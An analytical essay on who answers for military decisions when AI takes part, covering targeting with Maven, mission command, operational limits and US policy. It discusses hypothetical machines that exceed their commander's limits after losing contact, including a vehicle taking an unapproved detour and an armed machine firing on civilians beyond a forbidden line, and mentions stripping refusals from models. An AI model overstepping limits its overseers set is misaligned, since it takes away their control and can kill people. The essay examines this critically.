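# Responsibility in Military Command When AI Takes Part: Intent, Limits, Escalation and Accountability

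## How military decisions are made and where AI takes part

Military command is the lawful authority an officer holds over subordinates by rank or appointment, and it carries a duty to answer for what they do. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that commanders and their staffs once did by hand. Software picks possible targets out of sensor data, ranks them, suggests plans and, in some weapons, guides the last moments of an attack. The rules about who answers for the result have changed much less. US policy still requires people to select every target, as Defense One (2026) noted in an article on American targeting in Iran.

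Responsibility in military command that uses AI is a matter of ethics and law as much as engineering. It concerns several participants in a decision process that predates AI: the person who states the purpose of an operation, whoever sets its limits, the AI system that carries out part of it, and the person who decides whether to widen the fighting.

### One strike, from order to assessment

Suppose US forces plan to bomb a fuel depot that supplies an enemy's air defences. They would follow the joint targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides into six phases. Staffs often work on several phases at once.

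The President and the Secretary of Defense give political authorisation and decide what the armed forces are to achieve. Software has no formal part in that decision, but it may well have processed some of the intelligence they see.

A joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' units in the operation, then turns this guidance into a plan. She issues her commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. She also sets target priorities, the standard for identifying targets, the actions her forces may take against them, and which subordinates may validate or approve them. Her orders include rules of engagement, which state when and how troops may use force. A decision-support system (software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides) can propose courses of action at this stage. In June 2026 the Pentagon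 launched a programme named Agent Network for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026).

Analysts handle target development. They study the enemy's air defences as a system and assess how much the depot contributes to it, how fast the enemy could repair the depot and what reserves exist elsewhere. If the commander thinks a site is easy to mistake for something else, or suspects that civilians also use it, she can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, the agencies' reply clarifies the risk for her but does not reduce it or shift any of it to them, and the decision remains hers.

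AI now plays a large part in this step. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines streams of intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that adding language models raised the number of targets it could process in a day from around 1,000 to 5,000.

Legal review follows. A board checks that the depot fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The commander's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises but does not decide. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools. Software can easily compare coordinates with the list, but any errors in the list carry over into the result. Judging whether the military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians is harder.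 Trained staff estimate that harm with a standard method, but the Joint Chiefs do not allow anyone to make the judgment "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

The depot goes onto a prioritised list, which the joint force commander approves unless she has delegated the task. If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, a step best called referral. Software can suggest options at this stage. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool and continuing concerns about its governance. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

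Engagement is the attack itself. Planners assign aircraft and weapons, a unit prepares the mission, and a person usually releases the bomb. Some weapons can attack without a person taking that last step. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find a target. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage.

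The last step is assessment, in which staff judge whether the strike had its intended effect and whether to repeat it. Software can sort the imagery, and the commander decides what the result means for the next round.

A staff can take its time over a fixed target such as a depot. For an unexpected target, the whole sequence has to fit into the current operation, usually a 24-hour period, and the Joint Chiefs accept that analysts may know the target in less detail. Faster software is most attractive for these targets, and also most worrying. Manson thinks the process behind a commander's final decision now moves so quickly that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Defense One drew a similar conclusion from the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Each step still has a named human decider, but it is less certain that this person has time to decide.

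### Kinds of system, and the human in the loop

Decision-support systems give their output to a person, and Bode divides them into three types by use. Descriptive systems gather and present data, predictive systems find patterns and estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Maven counts as decision support even when it produces thousands of targets, because a person formally decides what to do about them.

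An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the directive's definition the most commonly cited, but notes that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees.

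AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps, and some of them pass parts of the work to other agents. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that US Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, some of them in the role of network analysts. An agent can be part of a decision-support system or a weapon, so calling a program an agent does not establish whether a person approves the outcome. Agents add delegation between programs. One agent might assign a second to find all vehicles seen near a depot, the second might pass the task of identifying them to a third, and the officer would see only the finished recommendation. A commander doesn't see most of her human staff's intermediate work either, but she can call in the officer who did it and ask for the reasons behind it.

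Writers on the subject describe the human's role by its position relative to a decision loop. In Bode's account, a person *in* the loop must authorise the use of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. A person *on* the loop supervises a system that can find targets and fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. With humans *out of* the loop (Bode writes "off"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without them. Bode reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with nobody in or on the loop. The Pentagon's definition seems broader, since it covers weapons that can engage without further intervention, which would include a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it.

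These labels describe how a machine is being used at a given moment better than they describe the machine itself. An operator who confirms a target and then launches a loitering munition is in the loop. If the munition then loses its radio link and picks out a different vehicle by image recognition, no human is in the loop for that choice.

The labels also draw attention to the moment a weapon is fired and away from the steps before it. Bode warns that a human at the end of the process may reassure people but have little effect on the decision, while earlier choices about data go unexamined. Suppose software mislabels a civilian fuel store as a military depot during target development. The pilot who releases the bomb is fully in the loop but has almost no chance of catching the error.

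### The scale of use in 2026

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official said at a conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

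That is roughly 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many officers presumably shared the approvals, and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. Still, it is hard to picture one commander weighing each of them at length. AI is used even more widely outside targeting. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) notes that GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI service, has reached 1.5 million users.

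In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets of 7 January for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. A new unified combatant command needs legislation from Congress, but without it the secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. The command's mission includes building and sustaining unmanned systems as well as using them in combat, so one officer might have to answer both for how the machines are made and for how forces use them.

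### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and an example without AI helps to separate them. A captain orders a lieutenant to lead a patrol to a bridge and lets him choose the route. On the way, the lieutenant sets up a roadblock. A car fails to stop, a soldier fires, and the civilian driver dies.

Authority is the right to decide or give orders. The captain passed some of hers to the lieutenant, so he could choose the route and set up the roadblock. Being responsible for an act or outcome means deserving the credit or blame for it. Blame may fall on the soldier if he ignored the rules of engagement, on the lieutenant if he put out no warning sign, on the captain if she knew that the patrol had never trained for roadblocks, or on all three.

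Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The captain owes her colonel an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, and the colonel can relieve her of command. Liability is criminal or civil responsibility, which courts decide using their own legal tests. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Australian law, for example, the captain would be criminally liable for a soldier's war crime only if she failed to act when she knew of it or was reckless about it. People can therefore be held accountable even when no court would convict them. The Australian report *War crimes* uses this difference to argue that senior commanders should answer for their troops' crimes administratively, not criminally.

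The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) divides command into three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (make decisions and lead). It treats the first three as inseparable. Nobody can expect an officer to carry out a duty without the power to do so, and it is "difficult to see how responsibility can exist" without authority and accountability. This is a demanding standard to apply to software. A program can already do part of the decision-making, and an officer can give it something like authority, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a program to lead or to answer to a superior for its actions.

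The same body of thought includes the military maxim that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. The maxim is better read as meaning that delegation makes the subordinate responsible too, without relieving anyone above. Taken literally it is too strong, because the lieutenant plainly acquired responsibilities when he took the patrol, and under the Australian text commanders can delegate "some or all of the responsibility for the tasks" while keeping overall responsibility. The captain still answers for the mission and for how she delegated it, including whom she picked, what she told him and how closely she watched. She does not automatically take the blame for the shot. When the subordinate is a machine, the commander's responsibility is unchanged, but it is doubtful whether delegation has made anyone below her responsible.

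Accountability is also normative, meaning that it depends on what people owed to others and ought to have done, not only on what happened. Suppose the patrol took the wrong road because a navigation database was out of date. An investigator who traces the error to the database has found a cause, but a database cannot be held accountable. The investigator must still establish who had a duty to keep it current, whether that person could have done so, and whether they owed that duty to the patrol or to the people living along the road.

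An inquiry into what caused a failure and an inquiry into who is responsible for it can reach different results. A bolt may crack after passing every inspection that anyone could reasonably demand, so the failure has a cause but perhaps no one breached a duty. Conversely, the Australian Defence Force holds commanders accountable for what happens on their watch, whether or not they knew about it, contributed to it or were at fault. Its model is General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command in 2017, when a raid in Yemen resulted in a serviceman's death, the loss of an aircraft and between four and twelve civilian casualties. Votel told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility because he was the commander and answered for what was done in his region.

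Holding officers answerable when they are not at fault can seem unfair or merely ceremonial. The Australian text concedes that the practice "can appear cruel" to well-meaning officers, but defends it on the ground that troops and the public will not trust leaders who put themselves beyond it. The possible sanctions, which run from removal to trial, make it more than a ceremony. Still, the practice guarantees that someone will answer without showing whether that person did wrong, and this limit matters a good deal once machines are involved. A family whose relative died at the roadblock may reasonably want to know both who will answer for the death and whether that person was at fault.

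In some places, software now develops targets, proposes plans, checks lists and even releases weapons, at least in part. People still formally set the purpose of an operation, fix its limits and decide whether to escalate, that is, to raise the intensity or scope of the conflict. The Australian Defence Force holds that command depends on actions only human beings can perform. Carroll (2026), in The Forge's *Moral Machines on the Battlefield*, argues that machines can assist with decisions but cannot bear responsibility, and fears a gap in which something terrible happens and no one seems clearly accountable. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of such a system, so a chain of responsibility is always present. Both sides agree that people made choices along the way, but they disagree about whether those choices are enough to make someone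 answerable for what the machine then did.

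## Commander's intent and what a machine can be asked to carry out

The first of those human choices is to say what an operation is for. Suppose the captain who sent a patrol to a bridge had also told the lieutenant that its purpose was to let a supply convoy cross the river by dawn. If he finds the bridge destroyed, the order to hold it is useless, but because he knows about the convoy, he can look for a ford and guard that instead. The captain's statement of purpose is part of her commander's intent, and it matters most when the detailed orders no longer fit events.

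Mission command is built around such statements. The superior states the goal and the reason for it, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. The modern form goes back about 150 years to the Prussian Army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, but the idea is older. In 1778 American commissioners in Paris ordered the naval captain John Paul Jones to distress the enemy "in the manner you shall judge best", within the laws of war. War on the Rocks' *Technology-Enabled Mission Command* quotes the order. Many Western armed forces now say they follow mission command, though they differ a good deal in how they practise it.

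The case for commanding by intent rests on how little anyone at headquarters can foresee. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. In her chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt quotes this line and adds the example of Goose Green, a Falklands War battle in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

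### What a human subordinate brings

The captain's sentence about the convoy is enough only because the lieutenant supplies most of its meaning. He knows from training that the ford must support the convoy's heaviest truck. He knows roughly how many casualties she would accept to get the convoy across. He also knows, without being told, that he may not clear the far bank by shelling a village.

Australian doctrine bases mutual trust between commander and subordinate on competence at the task in hand. The captain expects the lieutenant to use his judgment, and he expects her to support him if a sensible risk turns out badly. The doctrine also makes disciplined initiative a duty, so a subordinate must act on his own to reach the desired end state, within the limits his commander has set. A lieutenant who waited at the ruined bridge for instructions would also have failed.

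He can also object. He might ask whether the convoy could wait a day, or report that the only ford is under fire. If the captain ordered him to shoot prisoners to save time, he would have to refuse. A subordinate who could have refused a criminal order and didn't shares the blame for it. His questions also help the captain find what is wrong with her plan while she can still change it.

### From control to command

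Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines, under the name "meaningful human command". It would replace "meaningful human control", the more familiar demand that a person supervise a system closely enough to intervene. They argue that an enemy can jam the radio link such supervision needs, and that waiting for a person slows the machine down. Under their scheme, the commander states the purpose, the bounds and the risk she will accept, and the machine works out the rest. It may also split up the task and pass parts of it to other machines. Each robot would hold the equivalent of a rank to show what it is fit to do.

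Hepworth and his co-authors examine how much of mission command can apply to machines, starting from a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, a security specialist. Bunker wrote that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", as quoted by AUSA, the Association of the United States Army, which published his paper. The table compares his verdicts on whether each principle can apply to a machine with the revised verdicts that Hepworth and his co-authors propose.

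| Principle of mission command | Bunker, 2020 | Revised, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Risk acceptance | Applies | Applies |
| Commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies |
| Mission orders | Applies in part | Applies |
| Shared understanding | Applies in part | Applies, in the sense that the commander can have confidence in how the machine functions |
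| Disciplined initiative | Applies in part | Applies, within set bounds |

The four upgrades depend heavily on a fictional case, in which the machine does well because the writers chose that outcome. The case can illustrate what it would mean for a machine to carry out a commander's intent, but it is poor evidence that any machine can. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has formalised or even defined the machine's half. When they say that the principle applies, they seem to mean that a commander can rely on a tested machine within known bounds. Such reliance is useful, but it is much less than the understanding the captain shares with her lieutenant.

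Both assessments treat risk acceptance as something a machine can do because machines are good at calculating risk, but accepting a risk requires having something to lose. An insurer's software can price the risk of a house fire, but the homeowner and the insurer bear the loss if one happens. A machine has no career or life at stake, so the person who sends it still has to accept the risk. Nichols, who wants officers to command AI agents as subordinates, also says that humans must own the risk.

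Because trust between people and machines cannot be mutual, the scheme depends on people trusting the machines, and soldiers' willingness to do so varies with who is in charge. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed US military cadets and found them more willing to deploy in "centaur" teams, where people direct machines, than in "minotaur" teams, where a machine directs people. But in Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a 2024 podcast, Lushenko said that training can bring cadets to trust minotaur teams about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. He also surveyed more senior officers in October 2023, varying nine attributes of the technology. The nearly 100 responses showed that officers can be sceptical of partnerships with machines, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*.

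Surveys like these measure willingness. Whether a machine deserves the trust is a separate question, as the philosopher Adam Henschke pointed out in the podcast. Sparrow raised a different worry there, imagining a soldier at a checkpoint who, when asked what he is doing, can only answer that a computer told him to be there. That soldier has an order but no intent behind it that he could explain to anyone, or use to decide what to do if the checkpoint stopped making sense.

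### The evacuation vehicle

The fictional case begins when a munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software offers a fast route over open ground, a slower one partly under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that might drain its power. She chooses the second route and gives a spoken order. The uncrewed vehicle must put concealment before speed and report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify her and recommend what to do. The vehicle confirms the order and sets off.

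The trail is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey, and sends a short message. The commander agrees with the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, but it does not get through. The system queues a second message, saying that the vehicle is in a communications dead zone and is taking the detour immediately. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway along the detour, and replies that she approves. The soldier reaches the field hospital.

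On a one-hour journey, the commander's limit would be only three minutes, and the detour would add a little over four. If the earlier slowing also counts, the total delay is 9 or 10%, or up to six minutes. It is unclear whether the slowing counts, because her limit covers time lost by leaving the route, and the vehicle slowed down while still on it.

The word "notify" is a bigger problem. Taken literally, the order required the vehicle to send a message and a recommendation, but not to wait for an answer. On that reading, the vehicle did what it could to comply, and the detour needed no approval. Hepworth and colleagues read the order more strictly. They call the detour "originally unapproved" and have the commander note that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold to serve the larger intent. A human driver who had worked with her would probably know which reading she meant.

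On the strict reading, somebody has to answer for the minutes between the start of the detour and the approval. The commander is the obvious candidate, because she sent the vehicle through contested country, where she could expect to lose contact, and gave no instruction for that case. But the vehicle took the detour because a fail-safe mode relaxes the commander's constraints when the link drops. Engineers designed that mode, and officials certified the system for such missions months earlier. If the commander knew about the mode, she accepted it when she sent the vehicle, and the detour had her authority from the start. If nobody had told her, the vehicle was following the engineers' instruction in her name, and much of the responsibility shifts to them and to whoever approved their work without telling her.

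According to the case, accountability stays with humans, but it also sits at the level of the whole military unit, with its shared controls and norms. Armies do work like that to some extent, but shared accountability is little help to an investigator who wants to know which person should have foreseen a lost radio link.

Once the message arrived, the commander could have stopped the vehicle, so the rest of the detour was her decision. Her late approval suggests that the software had predicted her wishes correctly, but it cannot make her responsible for the earlier part of the detour. If it could, withholding approval could relieve her of responsibility, and she could wait to hear how the casualty was doing before settling whose choice it had been. She owes her superiors an explanation for the whole journey either way.

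### If the casualty dies, or the machine is armed

Suppose the soldier dies on the detour before the commander replies. His vital signs were stable at the fallen tree, and the track was impassable. If the detour was a reasonable choice at that point, his death does not make it unreasonable, and perhaps nobody is at fault.

The case is harder if the wounded man's blood pressure starts to fall halfway round, just as a shorter route opens up across bare ground. The commander said to put concealment before speed, so the vehicle stays under the trees, and he dies. By following her stated priority, the vehicle has defeated her purpose. A human driver who did this would have to explain why he stuck to an instruction that was killing his passenger. With a machine, the explanation has to come from the commander, who never said when the priority should lapse, and from the engineers, who decided how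 much weight a stated priority carries against the goal of the mission. She could fairly reply that no human driver would have needed telling. But she had relied on an understanding that the machine did not have, and someone should have warned her about that before she gave the order.

Now suppose the machine is armed and guards a river crossing. Its commander wants to stop enemy vehicles from crossing, but she has forbidden it to fire beyond a marked line without notifying her. Their communications link fails. Beyond the line, a truck carrying farm workers turns towards the ford. The software classifies it as hostile, and the machine fires because keeping to the limit would have let the truck through.

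The reasoning is the same as at the fallen tree, but approval would count for far less here, because nobody can reverse a killing and the two limits protect different people. The 5% figure was the commander's own planning margin, which she could waive whenever she liked, and her own side would bear the consequences. A limit on fire also protects civilians outside her force, and she cannot waive that protection for them, before or after the shot. Even if a machine may stretch a planning margin to serve her intent, it should not be free to stretch a limit on fire.

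Hepworth and colleagues say their concept extends to all military AI, but they illustrate it with the mission in which overstepping a limit is easiest to forgive. Nichols is more cautious about weapons. He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attack. Holding fire seems the better default for an armed machine that is out of contact, although an enemy could then keep it from firing by jamming its communications.

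### Authorising the action beforehand

Devitt deals with the loss of radio contact by having a human decide beforehand. In an advance control directive, a commander authorises a machine to take specified actions during a period when nobody will be able to intervene. The model for this document is the advance care directive, which came into use in the 1970s and lets patients say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

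Before signing the directive, the commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow down the simulation for fast systems, such as automatic cyber defences, and speed it up for slow ones, such as undersea patrols, so that she can follow each decision at a human pace. The directive sets out what the machine can do and in what conditions, which missions she authorises, and her goals and risk preferences. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is accountable for from the behaviour she has authorised.

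A directive for the evacuation vehicle might allow any detour of up to 10% during a loss of contact while the casualty remains stable, and require the fastest route if his condition worsens. Whoever signed the directive would then have authorised the detour before the vehicle took it, and the later approval would add nothing. This is the main advantage over delegation by intent, where the commander authorises a purpose and learns afterwards which action the machine took to serve it.

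According to Devitt, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, knew the relevant circumstances and were capable of acting on it. A commander who signs a directive after a partial or misleading briefing does not meet these conditions. Devitt also suggests that higher commanders should understand the directive for each system below them and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. In a task force with several thousand robots, senior officers would have a great deal to read, even if they got only a summary of the main decision points.

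Devitt cites extensive medical evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, since illness rarely follows the course that the patient and doctor discussed, and tells armed forces to take this seriously. Machines might be easier to plan for, because designers can restrict them to a few functions and they will not later depart from what was agreed. That helps against a disobedient machine, but not against an event that nobody thought of. For example, a directive that covers fallen trees may not cover a second wounded soldier lying on the track. A long list of authorised actions also begins to resemble the kind of plan that went wrong at Goose Green.

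The analogy is also incomplete because much of a directive's moral force comes from patients signing for their own bodies, while a commander signs for other people's. Devitt grants that the commander may face no physical danger, but replies that she still risks blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been involved in a wrong. Those risks give her a reason to be careful, but they don't amount to consent from anyone the machine might hurt. Devitt argues only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, a directive should set out the justification, and does not endorse any particular weapon.

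### Whether a machine can hold intent

A directive spells out as much as possible because its author doubts that a machine can be trusted to fill in the rest. Hepworth and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that a machine lacks a person's subjective understanding, but think it can have a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints, and that this is enough.

But a working model and a grasp of the point can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Their own paper describes a supply vehicle that keeps following an infantry platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its training gave extra weight to a familiar beacon, which the sergeant carries. The soldiers start to think of the vehicle as loyal, like a dog, but it would presumably follow anyone else who was given the beacon. In the same way, a machine that tracks the commander's purpose and one that tracks her stated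 priorities would behave alike until the purpose and the priorities called for different actions, as they did when the casualty's blood pressure fell.

Converting a commander's intent into machine-readable form drops whatever she left unsaid, including what she would think too obvious to mention. "Save the life, stay hidden, don't be late" becomes a destination, a detection threshold and a percentage. This was a bigger problem when commanders had to write in formal codes. A language model can take a spoken order and supply many of the unstated assumptions, because its training text is full of them. But the commander can't see which assumptions it has supplied, and its success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at the next. Nichols cites tests in which one of Anthropic's models solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, then twice failed a ten-second task that a model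 three years older had solved. An officer who has watched a lieutenant plan a river crossing can safely assume that he can read a map, but she can't safely make that kind of assumption about the model.

Whoever prepares the machine also controls its ability to object. Nichols removes the built-in refusals from the models he runs at home because he thinks vendors add them to limit their own liability or to follow a foreign government's rules. He thinks military engineers could do the same if they also train the model on the law of war and certifying officials test it before a unit gets it. He is probably right that a vendor's refusals are a bad substitute for a soldier's conscience. But removing them leaves the commander with a machine that is less likely to object when her order is wrong, and the official who certified it has in effect decided which orders it will object to.

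Defenders of machine subordinates can fairly reply to much of this that people misread intent too. Lieutenants guard the wrong ford, or obey the letter of an order because they are tired or afraid of the colonel. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) criticises the US military for favouring decentralised decisions even though situational understanding is the rarest quality in command. If few officers have it, a machine should have to do at least as well as the people who would otherwise go, rather than match an ideal lieutenant, before anyone gives it a task.

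It is fair to compare machines with human subordinates, but error rates alone do not settle the comparison. A thousand lieutenants will misread an order in different ways, and some will call to ask what it means, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all misread it in the same way at the same time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that when people rely on shared systems, fewer of them think differently enough to notice a deception. They also argue that officers acquire judgement by practising it and lose it by deferring to machines. If so, machines could come to compare well with human subordinates partly because the subordinates' judgement had declined.

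Nichols points out that copies do have one advantage, since engineers who find a flaw in one can correct it in all of them. Someone has to find the flaw first, preferably in an exercise. He proposes giving half a dozen officers a unit each for a year, with ten people and otherwise only agents. The officers would keep every mission order, every task the agents passed on and a record of every human intervention. Those records would show how often the agents interpreted an order differently from the commander, and who noticed.

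## Operational limits: who sets, enforces and changes them

A commander who doubts that a machine will interpret her intent correctly can restrict what it may do. Operational limits are the bounds on place, time, targets, force and risk within which a unit or machine may act. They matter more for a machine than for a lieutenant because they must partly replace the understanding that a commander and lieutenant would share.

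Suppose a commander sends six loitering munitions to hunt mobile missile launchers in a valley. She confines them to a box eight kilometres by five (area) for 40 minutes (duration). They may attack launchers but not the lorries that travel with them (target type), and she allows one munition per launcher (permitted force). They must hold off if the blast would probably reach an occupied house (acceptable risk), and break off if they lose their satellite position or if anyone approaches the target on foot (conditions for stopping).

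A munition can check some of these limits much more reliably than others. It can tell whether it is inside its permitted area and time window with a clock and a satellite receiver, unless the enemy is feeding it a false position. Its software must classify the object below to decide whether it is a launcher, and will sometimes be wrong. The munition may have no sensor that can detect whether a house is occupied.

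Limits on area and duration also reduce the number of mistakes the software is likely to make in applying the other limits. Suppose it mistakes one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a launcher. If 50 vehicles pass through the permitted area during the mission, there is about a 5% chance of at least one such mistake. If the commander enlarges the area and extends the time until 2,000 vehicles pass through, she should expect two. The limit on target type has not changed, but it now protects drivers much less well. Her information also goes out of date during the mission. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres in 40 minutes, so a road that was empty when she approved a 40-minute mission may not be empty by the end.

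### Four jobs

An operational limit involves four jobs. Someone with the authority to do so has to set the limit, and someone has to enforce it by keeping the machine within it. Someone may also have to change the limit during the operation, and someone has to record what the machine did and under which limits. A platoon leader who tells her soldiers not to cross a road can also watch the road, wave them across if the plan changes, and write the report. With a machine, these jobs are often divided among people who have never met.

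| Job | What a machine can do | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a limit | Suggest one or calculate its effects, but not authorise it | The commander who orders it, and makers and approving officials for limits they build in |
| Enforcing it | Most of the work for time and place, less for target type and risk | Those who designed, tested and approved the mechanism, and those who use it outside the tested conditions |
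| Changing it | Ask for a change, or become more cautious by itself | Whoever holds the authority to set that limit, or has properly received it from that person |
| Recording | Nearly all of it | Whoever has the duty to keep, protect and read the records |

The law sets some operational limits, rules of engagement add more, and the commander adds her own. Each level can normally tighten the limits it receives from above but not loosen them. Engineers also set limits, often without calling them that. If they trained a munition's software only on pictures of launchers in summer, the munition has a seasonal limit that isn't written in any orders.

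A machine that loosens its own limits uses authority that nobody gave it. If it becomes more cautious by itself, the decision to attack stays with a person, although the mission may fail and a launcher the machine did not attack may go on to kill people.

People can overstep in the same way. Suppose a launcher drives 300 metres out of the box, and the sergeant at the console can drag the edge of the box to include it. The software checks that his login has the right permissions, but his authority to move the line depends on the commander's orders. If the commander has reserved that decision for herself and the system lets every operator redraw the box, the designers have made it easy for the sergeant to exceed his authority without noticing.

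### Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the main American policy on these matters is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

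The directive does not define "appropriate". Leaving the word open makes sense because a gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles has seconds to react and few civilians near it, while a drone over a town has more time and many more people below. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, said he and his colleagues wrote the directive to adapt to new technology. But this flexibility leaves an investigator of a bad strike with no fixed standard for deciding that there was too little human judgment.

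The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. It sets out a procedure for approving weapons that can attack without further human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with a defence official's statement to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

Senior officials must review such a weapon twice. Before formal development begins, three of them must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before forces receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures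 change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, if the officials had approved the commander's munitions for attacking launchers in open desert, the army would need a new review before loading new software and using them against lorries in a city.

Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review and go through the ordinary approval process. So do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. Supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

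The directive also requires realistic tests that give enough confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot stay within that time and area must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. By contrast, the evacuation vehicle imagined by Hepworth and colleagues had a fail-safe mode that relaxed the commander's limits when the radio link dropped. The vehicle would not have breached the directive, which does not cover unarmed vehicles.

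People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the valley, the general who allowed these munitions into the theatre authorises their use, the commander who draws the box directs it, and the sergeant at the console operates them. All three owe the same kind of care, and the directive does not specify how to divide responsibility for a failure among them. The armed services must also design screens and controls that trained operators can readily understand, so if the sergeant misread a confusing display, an investigator has reason to question the people who designed and tested it.

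The directive's most serious weakness here is its scope, which excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. On its face, that leaves out both Maven and Army Cyber Command's agents. The Joint Chiefs' targeting rules still bind the people who use Maven, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a senior official to approve changes to Maven's algorithms, even changes that alter which buildings appear on a target list.

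### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy it from several suppliers. Under it, commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for a set of obligations.

Those obligations are narrower than the phrase suggests. They forbid using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and they require respect for civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The passage does not cover mistaken strikes or harm to foreign civilians, so the accountability clause is not a rule about who answers for a wrongful attack. Commanders' duties under the law of war come from elsewhere and still apply, and another part of the memorandum requires AI systems to comply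 with applicable law.

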